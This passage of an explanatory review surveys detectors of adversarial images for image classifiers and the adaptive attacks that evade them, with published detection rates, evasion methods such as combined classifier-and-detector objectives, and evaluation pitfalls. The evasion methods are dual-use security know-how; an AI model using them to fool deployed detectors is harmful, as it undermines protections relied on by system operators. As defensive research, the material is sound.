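where μ is the average natural image. A few early directions capture most of the variation, so the later coefficients of natural images are usually small. Hendrycks observed that they vary more in adversarial images, and used the variance of these late coefficients as a score. The method needs only natural images, and an image is suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold. In their summary of published results, Aldahdooh and colleagues put its detection rate at over 90% on MNIST but note that it was not effective on CIFAR-10.

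Li and Li applied principal component analysis to the outputs of a network's layers and trained a chain of classifiers on the results, using both natural and altered images. An image had to pass every classifier. The chain detected more than 85% of adversarial images made by two early attacks, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### Distances inside the network

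Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a new list of numbers. In the later layers, images of the same class usually have similar lists, so a detector can check whether an image labelled "cat" resembles the cats in the training data. Below, h(x) is the list that one layer produces for image x.

Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), measured how crowded the area around an image is. They used the last hidden layer and compared the image with the N training images of its predicted class:

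K(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

This is a kernel density estimate. The width σ determines how close a training image must be to add much to the sum. If σ is 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 adds only 0.02. A low total means the image being checked is far from training images with the same label.

An altered image can also lie close to a class without the model being sure of its label. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure based on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They ran the network T times on the same image and calculated how much the predictions p₁, …, p_T varied around their average p̄:

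U(x) = (‖p₁‖² + … + ‖p_T‖²) / T − ‖p̄‖²

U is 0 if all the runs give the same prediction. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), U is 0.5. This measure works only for networks with dropout layers.

A simple classifier then combines the two measures. Its training data includes natural images with random noise, labelled as harmless, so that the detector does not just learn to flag noise. Feinman and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 90% or more in some cases.

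Ma and colleagues, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), replaced density with a measure of how an image's neighbours are spread out. If r₁, …, rₖ are the distances from h(x) to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is:

LID(x) = −k / [ln(r₁/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)]

An image with three neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 3.1. If the distances are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, its LID is about 19. Similar distances give a higher LID because most of the volume in a space with many dimensions is near the outer edge, so neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. The method assumes that a perturbation pushes an image off the fairly simple surface where natural images lie and into a region with more dimensions, which raises the LID.

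The detector calculates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer and learns how to weight the layers by training on natural, noisy and altered images. Aldahdooh and colleagues put its reported detection rates at over 90% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective when the attacker made the images with a different network from the one that received them.

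The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For each class c, the detector calculates the average μ_c of the training images at a given layer. It also estimates a covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance to the class is then:

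D_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, an image 3 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 9. The same difference in the second feature gives only 0.09, because that feature often varies by much more than 3 units.

The detector scores each layer by the image's distance to the nearest class. Before scoring, it changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to that class, which improves the results. It then combines the layer scores using weights learned from labelled examples.

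The method assumes that each class roughly follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Lee and colleagues checked this by using the nearest class as the predicted label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this was at least as accurate as the network's normal output. Aldahdooh and colleagues list detection rates above 90% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only for the fast-gradient attack.

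### Comparing predictions before and after a change

A perturbation that misleads a model often depends on exact pixel values, so a small change to the image can undo it. The same change should barely affect the prediction for a natural photograph. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a detector that needs no altered images for training. It simplifies, or "squeezes", the image in one of three ways:

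- **Fewer colours.** With b bits per channel, a value v between 0 and 1 becomes round(v × (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1). With one bit, an attacker who changes a value from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing, because both round to 0.
- **Median smoothing.** Each pixel takes the median value of a small window. This removes isolated changes, such as a white pixel in a dark area.
- **Non-local smoothing.** The program finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them, which cancels out noise but keeps edges sharp.

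If g(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards.

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a model labels it a dog. The table compares this image with a natural photograph of a dog, using invented probabilities.

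| | Dog | Cat | Fox | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered cat, original file | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Altered cat, squeezed | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Natural dog, original file | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Natural dog, squeezed | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The differences for the altered image are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.03, which total 1.60. For the natural image they are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, which total 0.08. The model gives the same prediction for both original files, so a detector could not have told them apart from the model's confidence alone.

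Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of natural training images exceeded it. They combined several squeezers and used the highest score because a defender usually cannot know which attack to expect. They tested the detector on up to 11 attacks, assuming an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector.

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | False positive rate |
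|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector would flag the altered cat and pass the natural dog with the CIFAR-10 threshold, but would flag both with the MNIST threshold. Turning a handwritten MNIST digit into pure black and white barely affects the prediction, so even a tiny change is suspicious. Smoothing a small CIFAR-10 photograph, however, can remove details that the classifier needs. Median smoothing alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on natural photographs from 94.8% to 89.3%, though it raised accuracy on adversarial ones from 2% to 77%.

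The averages also combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of images made with the various versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 21% of fast-gradient images. This surprised Xu and colleagues, because the fast-gradient method is one of the oldest and simplest attacks. They suspect its larger perturbations survive the squeezing. The figures for single attacks are rough, because each attack had only 100 starting images and the researchers measured detection on about half of the altered copies.

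If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 58 false alarms for each adversarial image it caught. Xu and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 1.28%. This would reduce false alarms to about 21 for each adversarial image caught, but the detector then caught only 62% of successful attacks.

### Measuring the distance from normal images

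MagNet, which Meng and Chen introduced in *MagNet* (2017), also learns only from natural images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter description and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Training on natural images minimises the average squared error, so the autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding images like those and should do worse on others. The score is the reconstruction error:

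E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. As *Security Matters* (2018) explains, the threshold comes from a separate set of natural images. Meng and Chen wanted it low enough to catch slight perturbations without flagging too many normal images. They found that two detectors were enough, one using the L2 norm and the other the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels.

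A small perturbation may leave the reconstruction error almost unchanged and still alter the label. MagNet therefore has another test, which compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images, much as feature squeezing does. If these predictions are P and Q, and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are the same and about 0.69 when they have no class in common. MagNet flags the image if the divergence exceeds a threshold. Images that pass the tests then go through an autoencoder that tries to remove any remaining perturbation, as *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes.

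Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing, setting feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%. MagNet's autoencoder apparently describes normal digits better than normal photographs, which are far more varied.

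PixelDefend replaces the autoencoder with a network that estimates how probable an image is, based on the natural images it was trained on. It then ranks this probability among those of the training images. If only 30 of 10,000 training images are less probable, the new image is in the lowest 0.3%, and a system could flag every image below a chosen percentage. Aldahdooh and colleagues give its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 as 80% to 89%. Some later detectors rebuild the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and then compare the result with the original.

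### Eight detectors under the same conditions

The original papers used different classifiers, attacks and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same classifiers and the same altered images. They added Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. In their main test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector.

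Four of the eight were the kernel density method with dropout, LID, feature squeezing and MagNet. The others were newer:

- NSS measures 18 statistical features of the pixels that are fairly regular in natural photographs, and trains a classifier on them.
- DNR attaches extra classifiers to several layers of the network and flags an image if their combined confidence is low.
- SFAD also attaches extra classifiers, and looks for low confidence, high uncertainty or disagreement with the main classifier.
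- NIC learns the normal values at each layer and the normal relationship between one layer and the next.

The table gives the average percentage of successful attacks that each detector caught, with its average false positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Density and dropout | 53 (2) | 49 (9) | 46 (4) | 31 (2) |
| LID | 76 (1) | 59 (11) | 67 (10) | 46 (8) |
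| NSS | 77 (0) | 54 (1) | 48 (7) | 45 (22) |
| Feature squeezing | 95 (5) | 35 (5) | 44 (5) | 29 (5) |
| MagNet | 79 (0) | 40 (0) | 10 (1) | 1 (1) |
| DNR | 67 (10) | 34 (10) | 27 (10) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90 (11) | 50 (11) | 52 (11) | 35 (16) |
| NIC | 100 (10) | 86 (10) | 79 (10) | 100 (10) |

NIC had the highest recall on every dataset, but it also flagged about one natural image in ten. Oddly, it caught every altered image from every attack on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest dataset, but missed a fifth of them on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not explain this, and NIC may have picked up some other difference between the natural and altered images.

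MagNet's scores are probably too low. The researchers tested only its reconstruction error, without the comparison of predictions or the cleaning step. On the three colour datasets, its thresholds were also stricter than intended, flagging fewer than 1% of natural test images instead of the target 5%. Still, on Tiny ImageNet, MagNet flagged altered images hardly more often than natural ones. The researchers suspect that they also chose an unsuitable width σ for the density method on that dataset, which may have lowered its scores.

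### Why the choice of attacks matters

Feature squeezing caught 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 in the original paper and 44% in the review. The classifiers differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. Six of the 11 attacks in the original paper were versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which feature squeezing detects well. In the review, 13 of the 18 attack settings were fast-gradient attacks or repeated versions of them. Feature squeezing caught less than 1% of the images from the strongest repeated attacks. These attacks push an image so far towards the wrong class that the squeezed copy usually gets the same wrong label, so the score stays near zero.

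MagNet, by contrast, is weaker against smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it detected all the fast-gradient images with a perturbation limit of 32/255, but only 3% of those with a limit of 16/255. Larger perturbations are harder for the autoencoder to reproduce, so they increase the reconstruction error.

In the review, NSS was trained on images from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast-gradient step from a random starting point. On CIFAR-10, NSS caught 93% of the attack's images when the L-infinity limit was 16/255, but only 7% when the L2 limit was 0.25, the same rate at which it flagged natural images. The L-infinity limit allows a change of up to about 3.5 in the L2 norm, 14 times the L2 limit, so a detector trained on large perturbations again failed on small ones.

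LID and the density method had an advantage because the researchers trained them separately on each attack they were tested against. A real defender would not know which attack was coming. To test whether the training still helped when images were made differently, the researchers made new ones with a substitute classifier, which on CIFAR-10 had almost the same structure as the original. LID caught 98.6% of images from one strong repeated attack on the original classifier, but only 1.3% when the images came from the substitute. This supports Lu and colleagues' finding about images made with a different network. The attacker in this test still knew nothing about the detector, and knew less about the classifier than before.

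Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend more work on detectors that learn only from natural images, because these do not depend on a list of known attacks. Their results support this reason but do not support any particular detector. Feature squeezing and MagNet both learn only from natural images, and each missed almost all the altered images from some attacks, so setting a threshold without altered images does not make a detector equally sensitive to all of them.

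### Why the dataset matters

Adversarial images are easier to detect on MNIST because fooling a digit classifier takes a much larger perturbation. In the review, fast-gradient images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 89% to 14%. On MNIST, the classifier was still 77% accurate at a limit of 32/255, and the attack needed 80/255 to reduce its accuracy to 9%. Digits also have plain backgrounds, where such a change stands out more than it does among the texture and noise of a photograph.

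Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that detection also depends on the classifier. They mapped which areas of an image most influenced its label. On MNIST these were mainly the strokes of the digit, but on CIFAR-10 they often included the background. A perturbation in the background can change the label while leaving the network's internal values close to normal, which makes it harder to detect.

Larger photographs bring further problems. The review's figures for full-size ImageNet pictures come from other researchers' tests, in which LID caught about 82% of attacks with a false positive rate of around 14.5%. NIC had a false positive rate of about 14.6% on one widely used network and slowed that network by up to 28%. Feature squeezing needs almost no training, but the classifier has to process several versions of every image, which delays the answer.

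## What happens when the attacker takes the detector into account?

Detectors of adversarial images have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested in 2017. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers evaded newer detectors, including several that had withstood their inventors' own adaptive attacks. Attackers who know less about the system succeed less often. A 2024 method that trains detectors on adaptive attacks did very well in its inventors' tests, but those tests have weaknesses.

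### One search, two conditions

With a detector in place, an altered image must mislead the classifier and also get a score that the detector accepts. If the attacker can compute that score and work out how it responds to small changes in the pixels, one search can pursue both conditions. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write the combined aim as:

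minimise L(f, x′, t) + λ g(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the natural image, x′ is the altered one and ε is the largest change allowed. L is small when the classifier f gives x′ the label t that the attacker wants. The detector accepts an image if its score g is below zero, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to the detector.

A detector is secure if no image close to x meets both conditions, but a test only shows whether a particular search found such an image. When a search fails, either no such image exists or the search was not good enough. Many published detectors got good results because they were tested with poor searches.

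### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Seven of the detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those. They ran the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes, ideally large enough for a person to notice.

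Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Metzen and colleagues' detector, which works on an inner layer of the classifier, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. Li and Li's chain of classifiers did even worse. Its first stage had caught 80% of images from an early attack with no false alarms, but when Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the chain on their own attack, it wrongly flagged 92% of natural digits and 98% of natural photographs.

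Results on handwritten digits were a poor guide to results on photographs. Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for altered images, which caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs about which they had made no claims, the same method caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of natural photographs. If one photograph in 100 were altered, about 98% of the flags would be false alarms.

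Hendrycks and Gimpel's test examines the least important directions in the data. Carlini and Wagner found that in MNIST, these directions consist mainly of pixels near the border, which are almost always zero in a natural digit. The test detected ordinary attacks because they change these pixels slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and the difference between natural and attacked images disappeared there.

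The kernel density method, which flags images that lie in less crowded areas, also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered photographs lay in a more crowded area than the originals.

The table shows the results for all ten. The last column compares the average change the attacker had to make with the change that fooled an undefended classifier.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Change made by an attacker with full knowledge |
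|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 10% larger on MNIST |
| Separate classifier on pixels | Caught 98% on MNIST | 13% larger on MNIST |
| Classifier on an inner layer | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 | 34% larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Late principal components of pixels | Worked only on MNIST | Evaded, size not given |
| Classifier using only early components | Not tested | Smaller than for an ordinary convolutional network |
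| Principal components of inner layers | Flagged almost everything | Not tested |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not tested |
| Kernel density | Worked only on MNIST | 86% larger on MNIST |
| Dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 80% larger on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks | No larger |

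Carlini and Wagner's summary says that five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. This slightly understates the performance of Feinman and colleagues' dropout test, which Carlini and Wagner elsewhere call the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. But even when the changes to CIFAR-10 photographs were five times larger, they remained invisible. The changes that evaded the dropout and kernel density tests started to become noticeable only on MNIST.

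### Detectors that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no papers proposing defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences and circumvented them all with already well-known techniques. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

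Several of the thirteen relied on detection. The detector in Roth and colleagues' *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift more than they would for a natural image. Roth and colleagues claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. It worked because standard attacks produce images that are unusual in one of two ways. Some barely cross into the wrong class, so a little noise moves them back, while others go so far into it that the classifier is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues made images that were ordinary in both respects. These fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of them, though it does flag some natural images.

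Another defence combined a generative classifier, which judges each label partly by how well it can rebuild the image, with a check for unusual class probabilities. The check flagged only 20% of images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10 from an attack that ignored it. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the check succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and 90% of the time on MNIST. The failures on MNIST may not be due to the defence at all, because the MNIST classifier was so random that it mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time.

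The only defence outside image recognition was for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that this agrees with the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time, and the typical change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

Bryniarski and colleagues then took on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

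- The Honeypot defence plants weak spots in a classifier during training, so that attacks produce a pattern it can recognise.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on values from inside the network.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that transforms the image first.
- SPAM borrows from the search for messages hidden in pictures, and looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

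The next table shows how often an attack produced the chosen wrong label and escaped detection. The limits use the L-infinity norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first three columns of results are for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Original paper | New attack, limit 0.01 | New attack, limit 8/255 | Limit 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
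| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column shows that the detectors missed most of the attacks even when they flagged half of all natural images, a rate too high for practical use. The researchers who built the first two detectors confirmed that the new images evaded their systems. The SPAM result is less certain, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final classifier and did not test a more complex version from the same paper.

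### Attacks on statistical detectors

Many statistical detectors assume that altered images produce unusual values inside the network. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes the internal values for a set of altered images follow the same distribution as those for natural images.

When the attack matched only the fifth layer of a network, a statistical test at that layer detected it 3% of the time, but a test at the fourteenth layer detected it every time. The final attack therefore matched all layers at once, and 94% to 100% of its images received the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

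SAMMD, a newer version of the maximum mean discrepancy test, needs 30 to 50 images to detect ordinary attacks without fail. Kaya and colleagues tested it on 300 images from their attack, using three networks and two datasets. It detected the attack 28% of the time in one of the six network-dataset combinations and no more than 6% in the others. With 2,000 altered images, its detection rate rose to 78%, but few defenders would have that many images from one attacker, already separated from other inputs.

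The attack also worked on four detectors that judge each image separately. To catch 95% of the images from an ordinary attack, the kernel density detector had to flag 40% of natural images. To catch the same share from the new attack, it had to flag 95% of natural images, which is no better than chance. The other three had to flag between 88% and 92% for the new attack, though one of them, JTLA, already did poorly on the ordinary attack, where it had to flag 83%.

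### Why the inventors' own tests misled them

Some tests used weak attacks or stopped them too early. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combined several networks in an ensemble. Its original paper reported 48% accuracy under attack, but the main attacks ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

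Others pursued the wrong objective, as Carlini and Wagner did in their first attack on dropout. They combined the classifier and the detector in one function, as they had for other detectors, and dropout still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, dropout would have looked fairly secure. They then worked out why the search was failing and changed the objective, and 98% of the images got through.

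The weighted sum in the formula above can cause a similar problem. The search may push the detector's score far lower than necessary while the classifier still labels the image correctly, which uses up the permitted change on a condition already met. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The best value of λ is also unknown in advance and may change during a search. They designed their attack to avoid the waste, which largely explains the gap between the original results and theirs.

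Misleading gradients can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Most attacks depend on the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the attacker's objective. If a defence makes the gradient meaningless, the search fails even when adversarial examples exist nearby. k-Winners Take All is designed to do this by making the network's output jump after minute changes to the input. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% with an attack that did not depend on the gradient at any single point.

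It can also happen by accident. In another defence, an unnecessary series of mathematical operations made the gradients numerically unstable. Without those operations and with a better attack, the defence's accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%.

Many researchers also tested their defences with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without checking whether it suited their own. This may explain why adaptive testing became almost universal while its results remained unreliable.

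### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 paper with recommendations, most of which the papers they examined had not followed:

- Use the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method is acceptable only as a first check.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it.
- Report recall together with the false positive rate, preferably including recall at a false positive rate of 1%.
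- Test on more than MNIST.
- Release the code.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe two signs that an attack is not testing a defence properly. The first is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, since it could make the original image or recording unrecognisable. The speech detector's original evaluation included an unlimited attack that sometimes failed, so something was wrong with that attack. The second sign is that an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, which probably means the adaptive attack does not suit the defence.

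They also argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Kaya and colleagues' attack is a partial exception, since it worked on several detectors without adjustment. A general attack like that can expose a weak detector with little effort, but a detector that withstands it may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that detector.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to test the attack itself. The tester plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack can find it:

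1. Take a natural image and keep all of the network except its last layer.
2. Choose an altered copy at the very edge of the permitted range, and many copies closer to the original.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the copy at the edge a different label from all the others.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network.

The edge copy is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed. If the attack fails here, its failure against the real defence is very little evidence that the defence works.

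Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted image. But it may accept almost everything in this artificial setting, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, three of them detectors, and required a success rate of at least 95%. Eleven evaluations failed. Researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of these two was a detector by Yang and colleagues, who had originally attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. When Zimmermann and colleagues attacked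 both the classifier and the detector, the defended system's accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

In the other case, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing the error and running the attack for more steps reduced accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but its inventors had aimed it at the wrong labels, an error the test cannot detect. In the other, the planted examples were so easy that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, and failing does not prove that the defence is weak.

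A related approach looks for problems while the attack runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic checks for signs that a gradient-based attack has gone wrong, with a procedure for fixing each problem. They are simpler to add to an existing test than Zimmermann and colleagues' method, but that method gives more direct evidence because the right answer is known.

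### Does the attacker need full knowledge?

A defender might object that laboratory tests are too strict, because few attackers have a company's detector and all its parameters. A detector that fails these tests may still stop most of the people who try to get past it.

To test an attack without direct access to the target model, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a model on each half. The attacker had full access to one model and used it to attack the other, relying on transferability. On MNIST, this attack succeeded 98% of the time against Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector, with an average L2 change of 5.3. It succeeded equally often without a detector, with a change of 5.1. An attacker with direct access to the undefended model needed a change of only 2.05. Keeping the model secret therefore made the attacker's changes about two and a half times as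 large, and the detector added only another 4%.

Secrecy helped less when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, as when a service adds a secret detector to a publicly available classifier. Images made to evade one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector also evaded a second copy 84% of the time, and 98% when the attacker made the changes to the images 28% larger.

Kaya and colleagues' results give the objection more support. When they made images on one network and tried them on another, 24% to 46% got the chosen wrong label, compared with 94% to 100% when the attacker had full access to the target network. With 100 images, a test at the most sensitive layer detected the transferred attack 84% to 99% of the time, compared with at most 7% for the full-access attack. The same test detected ordinary attacks every time.

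The two studies probably differ because Kaya and colleagues allowed only a small, fixed change to each pixel, while Carlini and Wagner let the changes grow until the images transferred. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and that success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. A detector can therefore be a real obstacle for an attacker who has one chance against an unfamiliar model.

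But attackers do not always need to rely on transfer. Some attacks need only the final label that a system returns, and Tramèr and colleagues note that these can do as well as gradient-based attacks if they run for long enough. Such attacks do poorly against defences with random components. Secrecy therefore protects a system best when outsiders cannot repeatedly submit images and see the results.

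Even a failure rate of more than half may not deter an attacker who can easily send many different images. The failure rate matters more where a single flagged image leads to a blocked account or an investigation.

### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

Defenders can also train a detector against attacks designed to evade it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, 2024) think that real attackers are likely to know at least something about a detector. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses Bryniarski and colleagues' attack to make images meant to fool both the classifier and the current detector, trains the detector to flag them, and repeats this as the detector improves.

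This approach has a precedent in training classifiers on adversarial examples with the correct labels. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, such training was the only practical defence, apart from methods with mathematical guarantees, that had survived stronger attacks by 2022. It often makes classifiers less accurate on natural images, a problem RADAR avoids by training only the detector.

Lapid and colleagues trained six detectors on each of three datasets, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 on perturbations. Before RADAR, the detectors recognised ordinary attacks perfectly. The table shows their average results against the adaptive attack before and after RADAR, with attack success measured at a 5% false positive rate.

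| Dataset | ROC-AUC before | ROC-AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | about 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | over 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 0.00 | over 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

A ROC-AUC of 0 means that the detector gave every altered image a lower suspicion score than every natural one, so the attack reversed the ranking that the detector was trained to produce. After training with RADAR, most detectors also scored 0.99 or more when the attacker targeted a classifier not used in their training.

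RADAR also did better than older detectors in a direct comparison. With a limit of 8/255, the Honeypot defence, Dense Layer Analysis and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector stopped almost none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. ContraNet, a detector from 2022, stopped about 90%, and RADAR stopped 99.8%.

These are the best results of any detector discussed here, but the attacks in the tests were very similar to the one used in training. Lapid and colleagues tested the detector against the training attack, a similar attack from the same paper, and an ordinary attack not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that a model trained on an attack that misses many adversarial examples will not resist a stronger one.

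The results for smaller changes are a more specific reason for doubt. When Lapid and colleagues lowered the limit on how much the attack could change an image, the attacks generally succeeded more often, up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A good attack should not do worse under a larger limit, because any image allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. The attack must have missed images at the larger limit that would have evaded the detector, so the true success rate there is probably higher than the rate in the table.

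Lapid and colleagues also found that the search made little progress after the first few steps against a RADAR detector, which they interpret as a sign of robustness. They may be right, but a search also stalls when its gradients carry no useful information. A test with a planted adversarial example would help distinguish these explanations, but they do not report trying one.

At the setting Lapid and colleagues tested, RADAR's detector would reject one natural image in 20, although they write that RADAR removes the trade-off between accuracy on natural and altered images because the classifier stays the same. Training also took so much computing that they used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

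## Is detecting an altered image easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting an altered image may be easier than classifying it correctly, but by less than it seems. A detector only has to notice that someone has altered a photograph, while a classifier has to work out what the photograph showed before. However, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system that detects perturbations up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images with perturbations up to half that size. This classifier may be far too slow to use, but the proof makes many published claims about detectors hard to believe.

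### Robust error with and without a reject option

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system, g, which either labels an image or rejects it, whereas an ordinary classifier, f, always gives a label. Let x be a natural image with true label y, and let ε be the largest perturbation allowed.

- f fails on x if it gives a wrong label to any image within distance ε of x, including x itself.
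- g fails on x if it rejects or mislabels x, or if it gives a wrong label to any other image within ε of x. Rejecting an altered image is not a failure.

The robust error is the share of natural images on which a system fails:

robust error of f = Pr[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε]

robust error of g = Pr[g(x) ≠ y, or g(x′) ∉ {y, reject} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε]

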